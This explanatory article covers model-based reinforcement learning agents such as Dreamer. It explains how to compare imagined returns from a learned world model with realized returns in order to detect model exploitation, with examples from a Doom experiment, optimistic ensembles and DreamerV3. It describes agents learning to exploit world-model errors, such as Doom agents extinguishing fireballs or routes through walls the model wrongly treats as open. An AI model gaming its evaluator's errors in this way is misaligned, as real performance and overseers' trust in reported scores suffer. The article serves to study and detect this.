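# Comparing imagined and realized returns to detect exploitation of learned world models

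## What are imagined and realized returns?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some agents first learn a world model, a set of neural networks that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and then do much of their practice inside its predictions. This reduces the need for real interaction, which can be slow and unsafe on a robot. The imagined return is the total reward that the world model predicts for a behaviour, and the realized return is the total reward that the same behaviour collects in the real environment. Because the world model is only an approximation, a behaviour's imagined return can be high when its realized return is not. Comparing the two can help show whether an agent has learned its task or has learned to exploit the model's errors.

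### Policy, reward, return and value

In a small example maze, an agent pushes a dot, or point mass, from the top-left corner to a goal in the bottom-right. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout as a toy problem. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze from above, and chooses an action, here a push in some direction. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

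The return adds up the rewards from some time step onwards and gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

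The value of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy. We take an average because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. A spot two steps from the goal gives no reward itself but has a high value under any policy that heads for the goal.

### The parts of the world model

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, which Danijar Hafner and co-workers have developed since 2019. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. Its world model predicts in terms of a latent state, a compact vector that represents the situation. The latent state combines a memory of what has happened so far, h, with a sampled description of the present moment, z. Six networks produce or use this state.

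| Part | What it computes | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | the memory h, from the previous latent state and action | the errors of the predictions that depend on h |
| Encoder | z, from h and the real observation | how well z supports the other predictions, and how predictable z is |
| Dynamics predictor | a guess at z, from h alone | the encoder's output for the same step |
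| Reward head | the reward, from h and z | the reward that the environment paid |
| Continuation head | whether the episode goes on, from h and z | the recorded end of the episode |
| Decoder | the observation, from h and z | the recorded observation |

The encoder and the dynamics predictor describe the same moment using different information. The encoder produces the posterior state, which takes the current observation into account, while the dynamics predictor produces the prior state, a forecast made without that observation. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes DreamerV3 in the same terms. Suppose the dot in the maze pushes against a wall. If the model has misjudged the wall, the prior state might place the dot on the far side. One picture later, the posterior state places it back on the near side.

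Training pulls the prior and posterior together by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. DreamerV3 gives this penalty a weight of 1 for moving the prior towards the posterior and 0.1 for moving the posterior towards the prior, so the forecast mostly adapts to the evidence. Both penalties switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training does not force the two distributions to match exactly.

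The reward head, the continuation head and the decoder all train on posterior states, because the recorded data always include the observation. During imagination they receive prior states instead. A reward head that is accurate on its training states may therefore predict the wrong reward for a prior state that resembles none of them.

### One training cycle

A Dreamer agent has two further networks. The actor chooses actions and so implements the policy. The critic estimates the value of a latent state under the current actor. Training repeats a cycle:

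1. **Collect real data.** The actor plays in the real environment. At each step the encoder updates the latent state with the new observation, the actor picks an action, and the agent stores the outcome in a replay buffer, its record of past experience.
2. **Fit the world model.** The agent draws sequences from the buffer and trains the six networks on them.
3. **Roll out in latent space.** Starting from the posterior states of those sequences, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next prior state, the actor picks again, and so on. DreamerV3 uses a horizon of 16 steps. The reward head, continuation head and critic label each state along the way.
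4. **Update the critic and the actor.** Both learn from the labelled rollouts, while the world model stays fixed.

The third step produces an imagined rollout. It uses neither the environment nor images, so the decoder isn't needed. In real play, the encoder corrects the model's state using new observations, but an imagined rollout has none. If the dot slips through a wall, nothing puts it back. Errors can therefore compound, and Murphy notes that rollouts tend to become less realistic as they move away from a state the agent really visited. This is a reason to keep rollouts short and start them from real experience.

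Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), does not repeat the first step. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and trains its policy without interacting with the environment.

### The λ-return

A rollout of 16 steps is too short for many tasks. If the route to the goal takes 40 steps, every reward in the rollout is zero, and the critic has to estimate the return from the remaining steps. After 16 steps the goal is 24 steps away, so with γ = 0.99 an accurate critic estimates 0.99²⁴, or 0.79. Discounting that over the first 16 steps gives 0.67, the correct return for the whole route. Using the critic's estimate in place of the rewards beyond the end of a rollout is called bootstrapping.

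Dreamer agents bootstrap at every step of the rollout as well as at the end, through the λ-return:

$$R^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t \big( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1} \big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

The predicted reward $\hat r_t$ comes from the reward head, and $\hat c_t$, which falls to zero when the episode ends, from the continuation head. The terms $v_{t+1}$ and $v_T$ come from the critic. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 0 the formula uses one predicted reward and then trusts the critic. At λ = 1 it uses all the predicted rewards and consults the critic only about the last state. DreamerV2 sets λ to 0.95. (The time indices here follow Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*; the DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 papers print $v_t$ in place of $v_{t+1}$.)

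Even with λ = 0.95, the critic has a large influence on this number. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so if an environment gave the same reward at every step forever, the first 16 rewards would make up only about 5% of the return, and the critic would have to supply the rest. With these values of λ and γ and a rollout of 16 states, a critic that overrates every state by 10 points raises the λ-return of the first state by about 9.7.

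The critic learns to predict the λ-return, which is computed partly from the critic's own estimates. DreamerV3 trains the critic on imagined rollouts with a weight of 1 and on replayed sequences, which contain rewards from the real environment, with a weight of 0.3. The targets for replayed sequences still use imagined returns to account for future rewards. DreamerV3 updates the actor using only imagined rollouts.

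### Why the actor moves towards overrated states

The actor is trained to maximize the λ-return. The λ-return can be large because the behaviour is good or because errors in the reward head, the dynamics or the critic inflate it, and the actor's update does not distinguish these cases.

This produces a bias even when the model's errors average to zero. Suppose ten routes through the maze are equally good, and the model's predictions are randomly too high for some and too low for others. The route with the highest prediction will usually be one whose prediction is too high. Murphy describes this effect, the optimizer's curse, for agents that pick actions by their estimated value. The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their expected values. An actor that trains on a learned model makes a similar selection repeatedly, among far more than ten alternatives.

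All generations of Dreamer put pressure on the actor to exploit model errors, though they compute its update differently. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first version, passes gradients back through the model. The predicted return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on imagined states, which depend on actions, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change each action to raise the predicted return. If that prediction rises as the dot approaches a badly modelled wall, the actor can learn to move toward the wall before any rollout has passed through it.

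DreamerV3 instead uses sampled returns, with a method called Reinforce. The actor samples actions in imagination, and training compares each λ-return with the critic's value for that state. An action becomes more likely if its return is higher than that value and less likely if it is lower. No gradient passes through the world model, but the returns still depend on its predictions. If an imagined push carries the dot through the wall to the goal, its return is high and the actor becomes more likely to push there. DreamerV2 used Reinforce for Atari games and gradients through the model for continuous control.

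Dreamer 4 keeps only the sign of the comparison, so a huge overestimate affects a single update no more than a slight one. It still pushes the update in the wrong direction. The agent also penalizes departures from a frozen copy of the policy that it learned by imitating the recordings. This penalty should keep the actor closer to behaviour that the data cover, but it does not correct the scores.

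An agent that keeps collecting real data can correct a model that predicts too much reward. The actor heads for places where predicted reward is high, and the model is then refitted using what happens there. Chen and colleagues call this self-correction. In the maze, the dot hits the wall, and the buffer now holds evidence that the wall is solid. Self-correction works less well when the model predicts too little reward, since the actor has little reason to visit those states. An agent that trains only on fixed data gets no new evidence about either kind of error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts learning in imagination with using a model to plan each action as the agent goes. In planning, a prediction error affects the immediate choice of action, whereas learning in imagination carries the error into the policy and the value estimates.

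### The return gap and model exploitation

The return gap is the imagined return of a policy minus its realized return:

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi, \hat{\mathcal M}) - J(\pi, \mathcal M)$$

Here π is the policy, $\mathcal M$ is the real environment and $\hat{\mathcal M}$ is the learned one. The notation for the two returns comes from *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which studies the size of the gap between them but ignores its sign. The sign matters for detecting exploitation, because the model overestimates the policy's return when the gap is positive and underestimates it when the gap is negative. The paper's imagined return sums predicted rewards over an infinite horizon, whereas a Dreamer agent's normally includes the critic's bootstrapped value. A fair comparison must account for this difference, as well as for starting points and discounting.

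Suppose the model has learned the maze well except for one wall, which it treats as open. A policy that heads through the wall reaches the goal in 15 imagined steps. A second policy takes a 40-step detour, which the model predicts correctly.

| Policy | Imagined return | Realized return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wall | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
| Detour | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first policy has the higher imagined return, but the second has the higher realized return. This reversal in the ranking of two policies is a value inversion. It does more harm here than the gap alone, because an actor that trains in this model will abandon a route that works for one that fails. A gap doesn't always cause an inversion. If the wall were solid in the model too, but the reward head predicted 1.2 for the goal instead of 1, the model would overestimate the return of every successful policy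 by 20% and still rank the policies correctly.

Informally, model exploitation is optimization that favours a behaviour because the model misjudges it, at the expense of real performance. *RENEW* (2026) applies the term to a policy that uses transitions the model gets wrong to reach high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) similarly describes policies that exploit a model's inaccuracies and may perform poorly despite high predicted returns. The term does not imply intent, since ordinary training can produce the effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition based on value inversions and states that the term has no single origin. Researchers earlier wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error", and "model exploitation" became the settled phrase only after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and co-workers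 in 2019.

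## How can the two returns be compared fairly?

A gap between the two returns can be attributed to the world model only if the returns differ solely in where the policy ran. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) study teams of agents that must limit a cost, such as units lost in a battle. They define the gap between imagined and real cost by running one policy from the same start for the same number of steps, once in the model and once in the real system. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) do much the same with a two-armed robot. The robot and the world model start from the same camera images and instruction, and the same policy, with frozen weights, controls both.

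### The measurement procedure

For a Dreamer agent, a fair measurement has six steps:

1. Save one checkpoint of the actor, critic and world model, and stop all training.
2. Choose n start states. For each, give the encoder the real observations up to that point, so that imagination begins from a posterior state.
3. Fix the number of steps, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the actor's choices.
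4. From each start, run many imagined rollouts and average their returns.
5. From the same starts, run the same actor many times in the real environment and average those returns.
6. Subtract the real average from the imagined average at each start. Report the mean difference with its sign and its standard error.

In symbols:

$$d_i = \hat G_i - G_i, \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

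Here $\hat G_i$ and $G_i$ are the average imagined and realized returns from start i, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the n differences. Pairing the returns by start removes the variation between easy and hard starts.

Combining results from different checkpoints can hide a gap between imagined and realized returns. *Dream-MPC* tracks the critic of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, on a simulated running dog. The critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them at the end, so the errors would partly cancel in an average over the whole run. Both returns must also come from the same policy. In TD-MPC2, a planner chooses the actions in the environment, while the critic learns the value of a separate policy network. Subtracting the planner's return from the critic's value therefore partly measures the difference between the two policies.

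The imagined and real runs also need to handle randomness in the actions the same way. In real play, DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor, according to the paper that introduced it, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a greedy policy, which always takes the actor's preferred action. Either choice works, but if only the real runs include noise, any drop in return that the noise causes will look like a model error.

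The choice of start states can bias the result. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a world model's published results on a navigation task with two rooms. One test required a goal recorded 100 frames after the start. Read literally, this rule admitted only the 6,056 of 10,000 recorded episodes that had run into the time limit, so the test would have drawn all its cases from the recording policy's failures. A rule that accepts only starts with at least H real steps remaining has a similar effect, because it drops the runs in which the agent soon succeeded or crashed.

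Some errors appear only over longer horizons. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) lowers the friction under a simulated walker that DreamerV3 controls. The policy's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200, but the imagined rollouts did not reflect this change. Over 16 steps, though, neither the real nor the imagined motion showed any sensitivity to friction. The effect appeared at 64 steps, once the slipping had accumulated. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap both at the actor's training horizon and at longer ones.

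Reporting only the size of a gap hides its direction. Ma and colleagues give an average absolute gap of 12.0 percentage points between imagined and real success rates. The model underestimated the policy in all three of their tasks: the imagined rate was 68.3% against a real 83.3% for sorting cubes, 92.5% against 96.7% for stacking bowls, and 33.3% against 50.0% for stacking blocks. Sampling error is also large with so few trials. If each of the 40 block-stacking subtasks counts as one independent trial, the real success rate alone has a standard error of about 8 points.

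A conclusion about one checkpoint can rest on many starts, but a conclusion about an algorithm needs several training runs, with each run's average as one data point. Even two runs with the same random seed can turn out very differently, as Nijjer (2026) reports in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. Berger and colleagues average over 5,000 samples per time step, from 1,000 starts in each of five training runs. The shaded bands in their plots show the standard deviation of the samples, which describes how much individual rollouts vary. The standard error of the mean would be about 70 times smaller if all the samples were independent, but they are not, because the 1,000 starts within a run share one world model.

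### Closed-loop, open-loop and one-step rollouts

The procedure above uses closed-loop rollouts, in which the actor responds to each new state. Evaluators also use two other kinds of rollout, which remove some sources of error and so make a gap between the two returns easier to interpret.

| Rollout | Source of the actions | Starting point of each prediction | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
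| Closed-loop imagined | The actor, reacting to imagined states | The previous prior state | The experience that trains the actor |
| Open-loop replay | A fixed sequence from an earlier run | The previous prior state | Accumulated model error under identical actions |
| Posterior-informed | The actor, reacting to states that real observations have corrected | The latest posterior state | The error of a single prediction |

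In the maze with a wall that the model treats as open, the dot passes through the wall during a closed-loop imagined rollout, and the actor then steers it to the goal. In the real maze, the dot stays on the near side, where the actor chooses different pushes. The same policy from the same start takes different actions once the states diverge, as Timor and colleagues point out in their proof about the return gap.

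An open-loop replay removes that difference by feeding the model the pushes recorded from a real run. The imagined dot still passes through the wall, but the actor chose the later pushes for a dot on the near side. Such mismatches between states and actions make open-loop replays good at exposing uncertain predictions, which is why Berger and colleagues use them. The replays are less representative of what the actor encounters in training.

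In a posterior-informed rollout, each new observation puts the dot back on the near side, so the dot never reaches the goal and the model never predicts the reward of 1. In this example, the one-step check shows no reward gap, even though the closed-loop gap is 0.86.

One-step checks can also miss a gradual loss of information. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam train a small classifier to detect an obstacle from the latent state of a driving agent. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.85 on posterior states and fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. This result comes from a single training run, but it shows why good one-step predictions do not guarantee a good rollout. In a one-step check, each new observation restores information that would be lost in a rollout.

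The meanings of "open-loop" and "closed-loop" vary between papers. Chen and colleagues call ordinary imagined rollouts open-loop because no real observation corrects them, while Berger and colleagues call the same rollouts closed-loop because the policy reacts to each imagined state.

### Three versions of the measure

The most direct comparison sums the discounted predicted rewards over H steps and subtracts the sum of the discounted real rewards over the same steps. It leaves out the critic, so it tests only the dynamics and the predictions of reward and episode endings. It therefore misses the critic's errors about rewards after step H. With rollouts as short as DreamerV3's, those later rewards can make up most of the return. Errors can also cancel within the sum. For example, the totals nearly agree if the model predicts a reward three steps too early.

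A second version takes the critic's value for a start state and subtracts the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of rewards from a real run. This comparison covers the whole predicted future and needs no new imagined rollouts. Chen and colleagues run four evaluation episodes every 5,000 environment steps and compare the critic's value at the start of each episode with its return. A single episode gives a noisy estimate of the average return, so *Dream-MPC* uses 100 episodes.

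The critic version is hard to interpret because it combines errors from the dynamics, the reward head and the critic's learning in one number. Chen and colleagues point out that a critic trained by bootstrapping is unlikely to converge exactly to Monte Carlo returns. In some of their tasks, the error was larger than the true value, even for the agent that kept collecting data. They suggest comparing the average predicted reward with the average real reward instead. This would keep the critic's errors out of the measure, but it would also leave them undetected.

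The third version subtracts the real reward from the predicted reward at each step. Berger and colleagues did this over 50 steps on four simulated control tasks and found that closed-loop imagined rollouts systematically overestimated rewards, while posterior-informed ones predicted them accurately. Plotting the difference at each step shows when the predictions start to diverge from the real rewards, which a sum cannot, but it does not test the critic.

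Berger and colleagues obtain the real reward by executing the imagined action sequence in the simulator. This is an open-loop replay, so the policy cannot react to what happens in the simulator. If the real walker starts to tip over at step 10, the actor might notice and recover, but the replayed actions stay the same. The replay can therefore earn less than the policy would have earned, which makes the difference larger than the policy's true return gap. The stepwise measure is good evidence about whether the imagined plan would have worked, but measuring the return gap requires the actor to choose its own actions in both the world model and the simulator.

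Stepwise comparisons are also sensitive to indexing mistakes. Nijjer reports a bug that paired each latent state with the action from a neighbouring step, which destroyed an agent's skills as it learned to copy its own successes. In a reward comparison, a one-step shift makes every isolated reward count as one false alarm and one miss. An evaluator can catch this by running the reward head on posterior states from recorded episodes and checking that the predicted peaks line up with the recorded rewards.

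### A false gap with a perfect model

Discounting and time limits can produce a large gap between imagined and realized returns even when the model has made no error. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step of an endless task, and the world model and critic are both perfect. The discount factor is 0.997, as in DreamerV3. The evaluator stops each real episode after 1,000 steps, which *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes as the default limit for many simulated locomotion tasks.

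| Real quantity | Calculation | Result | Critic's value (333.3) minus this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless discounted return | 1 / (1 − 0.997) | 333.3 | 0 |
| Discounted return over 1,000 steps | (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.003 | 316.8 | +16.5 |
| Episode score, without discounting | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | −666.7 |
| Discounted return over the last 100 steps | (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) / 0.003 | 86.5 | +246.8 |

Only the first row compares equivalent quantities. Subtracting the episode score, which most papers report, makes the critic look extremely pessimistic. Starting late in the episode makes it look extremely optimistic, because the time limit cuts off most of the future reward that the critic's estimate correctly includes. The second error is easy to make, since imagined rollouts in training start from states throughout an episode.

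This false gap depends on the policy, so it does not cancel when comparing two agents. The cut removes the most return from a policy that earns steady reward until the time limit, and none from a policy that earns no reward. In the control tasks that Chen and colleagues trace step by step, an episode lasts 500 of the agent's steps. If the Monte Carlo sum stops there, a policy earning 1 per step shows a false gap of about 74.

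Which return is correct depends on what the time limit means. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. In some tasks the limit is part of the problem, as in a game that lasts three minutes. The value of a state then depends on the time remaining, and 316.8 is the right value at the start of the example. In other tasks the limit only serves to reset the environment and vary the agent's experience. The right value is then 333.3, and the real return needs an estimate of the missing future:

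$$v(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} + \gamma^{T} v(s_T) \,\big]$$

Adding the last term brings the real side back to 333.3, but it also includes the critic's estimate in the realized return. If the critic overrates the final state by 10 points, this adds only 0.5 to the realized return after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps it adds 7.4, so a large part of the critic's error disappears from the gap. In a simulator, it is cleaner to let the real run continue past the limit. After 2,000 steps, the missing future rewards in the example are worth less than 1 point. The other clean option is to leave the critic out and sum rewards over the same number of steps on both sides.

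### Early termination

Some episodes end because of what the agent does, for example when a walker falls over. The imagined return then has to stop counting at the predicted end. With $\hat c$ as the continuation head's prediction, the weight on the reward k steps after the start is

$$w_k = \gamma^k \, \hat c_t \, \hat c_{t+1} \cdots \hat c_{t+k-1}, \qquad w_0 = 1$$

The weight on each imagined reward is the discount multiplied by the predicted probability that the episode lasts that long. Any critic value at the end of the rollout needs the same kind of weight.

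In one of Nijjer's tasks, a grid with lava, episodes lasted about 10 steps but imagined rollouts ran for 15. In about 99.7% of the rollouts, the imagined episode ended before the last step, but the scoring code kept adding predicted rewards and then a critic value from beyond the ending. These predictions were meaningless because the model isn't trained to be accurate about what follows an ending. Nijjer corrects the score by weighting each step by the probability of reaching it.

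Each return should be computed up to the end of its own rollout, even if the real rollout ends before the imagined one. If the real walker falls at step 20 but the model predicts that it keeps walking, the predicted rewards after step 20 are part of the model's error and should count toward the gap between the two returns.

### Ratios, replay averages and reward scales

Some evaluators divide the imagined return by the real one instead of subtracting. This works badly when real reward is rare. Suppose a maze policy has an imagined return of 0.86, and one of 1,000 real runs reaches the goal with that same return. The ratio is 1,000. If a second run succeeds by luck, the ratio halves to 500, while the difference only moves from 0.859 to 0.858. With no successes, the ratio is undefined. The ratio can also stay flat while the difference grows. In the figures from *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov,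 2026), the ratio stays between 50 and 67 from 100,000 to 500,000 training steps, while the difference rises fifteenfold.

Khassanov's real figure is the average reward in the replay buffer, not the current policy's return. DreamerV3's buffer can hold 5 million steps, most of them collected by earlier versions of the actor. Suppose an agent earned nothing for 900,000 steps and then learned to earn 0.5 per step for the next 100,000. The buffer average is 0.05, so a perfect model that predicts 0.5 for the current policy would appear to overestimate reward tenfold. If a policy has collapsed, old successes can keep the buffer average high, and an accurate model would appear to underestimate reward. When an agent trains on someone else's recordings, the buffer contains none of its own behaviour.

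The two returns also need to be in the same units. DreamerV3 predicts rewards on a transformed scale that compresses large numbers, so its code has to reverse the transformation before the predictions are summed. Its actor update also divides returns by their typical range within a batch when that range exceeds 1. With a range of 100, a return of 333 would enter the update as 3.33. Hafner and colleagues introduced this scaling so that one set of training parameters would suit many tasks, but a scaled return from a training log is not comparable with an environment score. Repeated actions can also cause a mismatch. Berger and colleagues apply each action for two environment steps, so 1,000 environment steps contain 500 decisions. The evaluator has to discount once per decision in both returns and count the rewards from both environment steps.

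### Partial observability

In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues describe imagination as fully observed, because the latent state contains everything the model uses to predict what comes next. In many tasks, however, the agent cannot see everything that matters in the real environment, which may contain facts that no observation has yet revealed.

The gap between imagined and realized return at a single start is hard to interpret when the agent can't see the full state. Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors and the agent has seen neither. A perfect model predicts an average reward of 0.5 for opening the left door. If the evaluator repeatedly restarts from one saved simulator state, the goal is always in the same place, so the real reward is always 1 or always 0, and the gap is always −0.5 or always +0.5. Over many different starts, the gaps average to zero. Selecting the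 starts with the largest positive gaps would therefore pick out cases where the agent was unlucky as well as cases where the model was wrong.

The agent's memory must also match between the imagined and real runs. An imagined rollout that starts from a posterior state carries information from everything the agent has observed in the episode. If the real run resets the actor's memory at the chosen start, the actor lacks that information. *Perception into Imagination* (2026), which tests agents in a maze that requires memory, handles this by starting its imagined branches from common histories.

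The time remaining can be a hidden variable. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. When the agent could observe the remaining time, the critic learned that the value falls towards the end of the episode. Without that information, it learned one average value for the whole episode. Such a critic will seem to underestimate returns from early starts and overestimate them from late ones, so the average gap will depend on the evaluator's mix of start times.

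## How large are the gaps found in trained agents?

Published gaps range from differences that the researchers call small to almost the full range of a task's score. In one of the large gaps, an agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in its world model but 193 in the real game. The size of the gap depends heavily on how random the model is and whether the agent keeps collecting real data. Studies also measure the gap in different ways, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

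### The Doom experiment

In an early and well-known case, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of the video game Doom. In the task, Take Cover, the agent moves left or right to avoid fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The return is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). An average above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

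Ha and Schmidhuber's agent is simpler than Dreamer. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train an encoder and a recurrent network. The encoder compresses each frame into a code of 64 numbers, and the recurrent network predicts the next frame's code and whether the agent dies. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chooses actions from the current frame's code and the recurrent network's memory. They trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many versions and builds on those that survive longest in the model. No gradients pass through the world model, and they never refitted it on the trained controller's own experience.

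The comparison of imagined and realized returns has unusually few confounders because both count time steps without discounting and the agent has no reward head or critic. Any gap must therefore come from the predicted frames or the predicted deaths.

The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over the next frame's code, and a temperature setting controls how random each sample is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned distribution. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes, and higher ones add randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

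| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

The ± figures describe how much individual runs vary. For comparison, a random policy scored 210 ± 108, and the best entry on the task's public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

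At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined score is 99% of the maximum, while the real score is no better than random. With so little randomness, the model never samples the outcome in which a monster shoots, so no fireballs appear whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would survive there, so the evolutionary algorithm had almost no basis for choosing between controllers. The largest gap in the table can therefore arise without the controller finding a clever trick, although Ha and Schmidhuber did see such tricks in early experiments, where the agent moved in ways that extinguished fireballs as they formed.

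The gap changes sign between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15. The controller with the best real score, 1,092 steps, scored 174 steps lower in the model. The controller with the smallest gap, at a temperature of 1.30, had a real score 339 steps below the best, so choosing the smallest gap would not have selected the best controller.

Some of these gaps are uncertain. If the imagined scores also average 100 runs, the standard error is about 86 steps for the gap of +277 at a temperature of 1.00, 78 for the gap of −174 at 1.15, and 30 for the gap of −21 at 1.30. The first gap is then more than three standard errors from zero, the second is a little over two, and the third is indistinguishable from zero. These standard errors cover only the variation between runs of the same controller, and a second controller trained at the same temperature might have produced a different gap.

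The researchers also use the temperature to change the imagined task. At temperatures above 1, the imagined fireballs move more erratically than the real ones, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The negative gaps at 1.15 and 1.30 therefore partly measure a handicap that the researchers added. A model can underestimate a policy without such a handicap, as Ma and colleagues found with their two-armed robot.

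For the same reason, the table does not demonstrate a value inversion. The controller trained at 0.10 has a much higher imagined score than the one trained at 1.15 and a much lower real score, but each played a different version of the imagined game. Showing a value inversion requires comparing both policies in the same model, so an evaluator would have to run all five controllers at a single temperature.

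Ha and Schmidhuber tune the temperature because raising it makes the model harder to exploit, but raising it too far makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. Choosing 1.15 over the other values required scores from the real game.

### An agent designed to be optimistic

In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that overestimates its returns on purpose. Optimism is a way to explore in reinforcement learning theory. The agent tries uncertain options as if they were good and corrects its estimates if they turn out badly.

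Their analysis shows how much optimism is useful. Let π* be the best possible policy, and let π_k be the agent's policy in episode k, when its world model is $\hat{\mathcal M}_k$. The real return that the agent loses by not playing the best policy splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*,\mathcal M)-J(\pi_k,\mathcal M)=\big[J(\pi^*,\mathcal M)-J(\pi_k,\hat{\mathcal M}_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k,\hat{\mathcal M}_k)-J(\pi_k,\mathcal M)\big]$$

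The second bracket is the return gap. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the model predicts 105 for the current policy, and that policy really earns 90. The first bracket is then −5 and the return gap is 15, which add up to the loss of 10. When the imagined return is at least as high as the best possible real return, the first bracket is zero or negative, so the loss can't exceed the return gap. An optimistic agent with a small gap must therefore earn nearly as much as the best policy, but one with a large gap may earn much less.

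The agent has an ensemble of learned dynamics models. At each imagined step, it runs all of them, keeps the highest predicted reward, and moves to the predicted next state with the highest critic value. This procedure selects inaccurate models more often, because their predictions lie further from the average and so are more often the most favourable. Pacchiano and colleagues found that the agent most often selected the models whose predictions lay furthest from the ensemble mean.

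Adding models can make the problem worse. If the models' errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of three predictions would on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten would be 1.54 too high. To limit this effect, Pacchiano and colleagues tested a rule that discards any model whose expected return is too far from the ensemble's mean. They did ten training runs for each setting on InvertedPendulum, a simple simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent needed to solve the task.

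| Permitted distance from the mean | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,850 ± 166 | 2,350 ± 300 | 3,300 ± 953 |
| 5 | 2,000 ± 274 | 2,575 ± 251 | 3,225 ± 675 |
| No limit | 2,000 ± 353 | 2,775 ± 467 | 5,850 ± 2,037 |

With ten models and no limit, the policy earned a high reward inside the model and close to zero in the real task. Pacchiano and colleagues plot both rewards over the first 3,000 steps but give no figures for the gap. Their text and the plot's caption assign opposite colours to the two curves, but the direction of the gap is still clear because the text describes it and solving the task in this setting took an average of 5,850 steps.

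This agent selects the most favourable prediction at every imagined step, so its gap is not typical of agents that use ensembles. The method it was adapted from, by Janner and co-workers, picks a model at random at each step to make any single model harder to exploit. Still, ten models did worse than three with optimistic selection, which is a warning that an ensemble's effect depends on how the agent uses it.

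### DreamerV3 with and without fresh data

Chen and colleagues tested how much the gap depends on an agent's ability to collect its own data. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 tasks: 18 that involve controlling simulated bodies, 8 with a robot arm, and 5 small arcade games. They trained each agent for a million environment steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. The whole project took about 2,000 training runs.

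They compared three versions of the agent. The Active agent is ordinary DreamerV3, which adds its own experience to the replay buffer as it learns. The Passive agent collects no experience and trains on random samples from the complete buffer of a finished Active agent. The Tandem agent also collects no experience, but it receives exactly the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, and only its initial network weights are different.

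The Tandem agent is the most informative of these because it should score about as well as the Active agent if good data is enough to train a good policy. Both offline agents often scored lower than the Active agent, the Tandem agent especially often. Even a slight change to the initial weights eventually produced a large difference in score, although Chen and colleagues tested this with only one seed.

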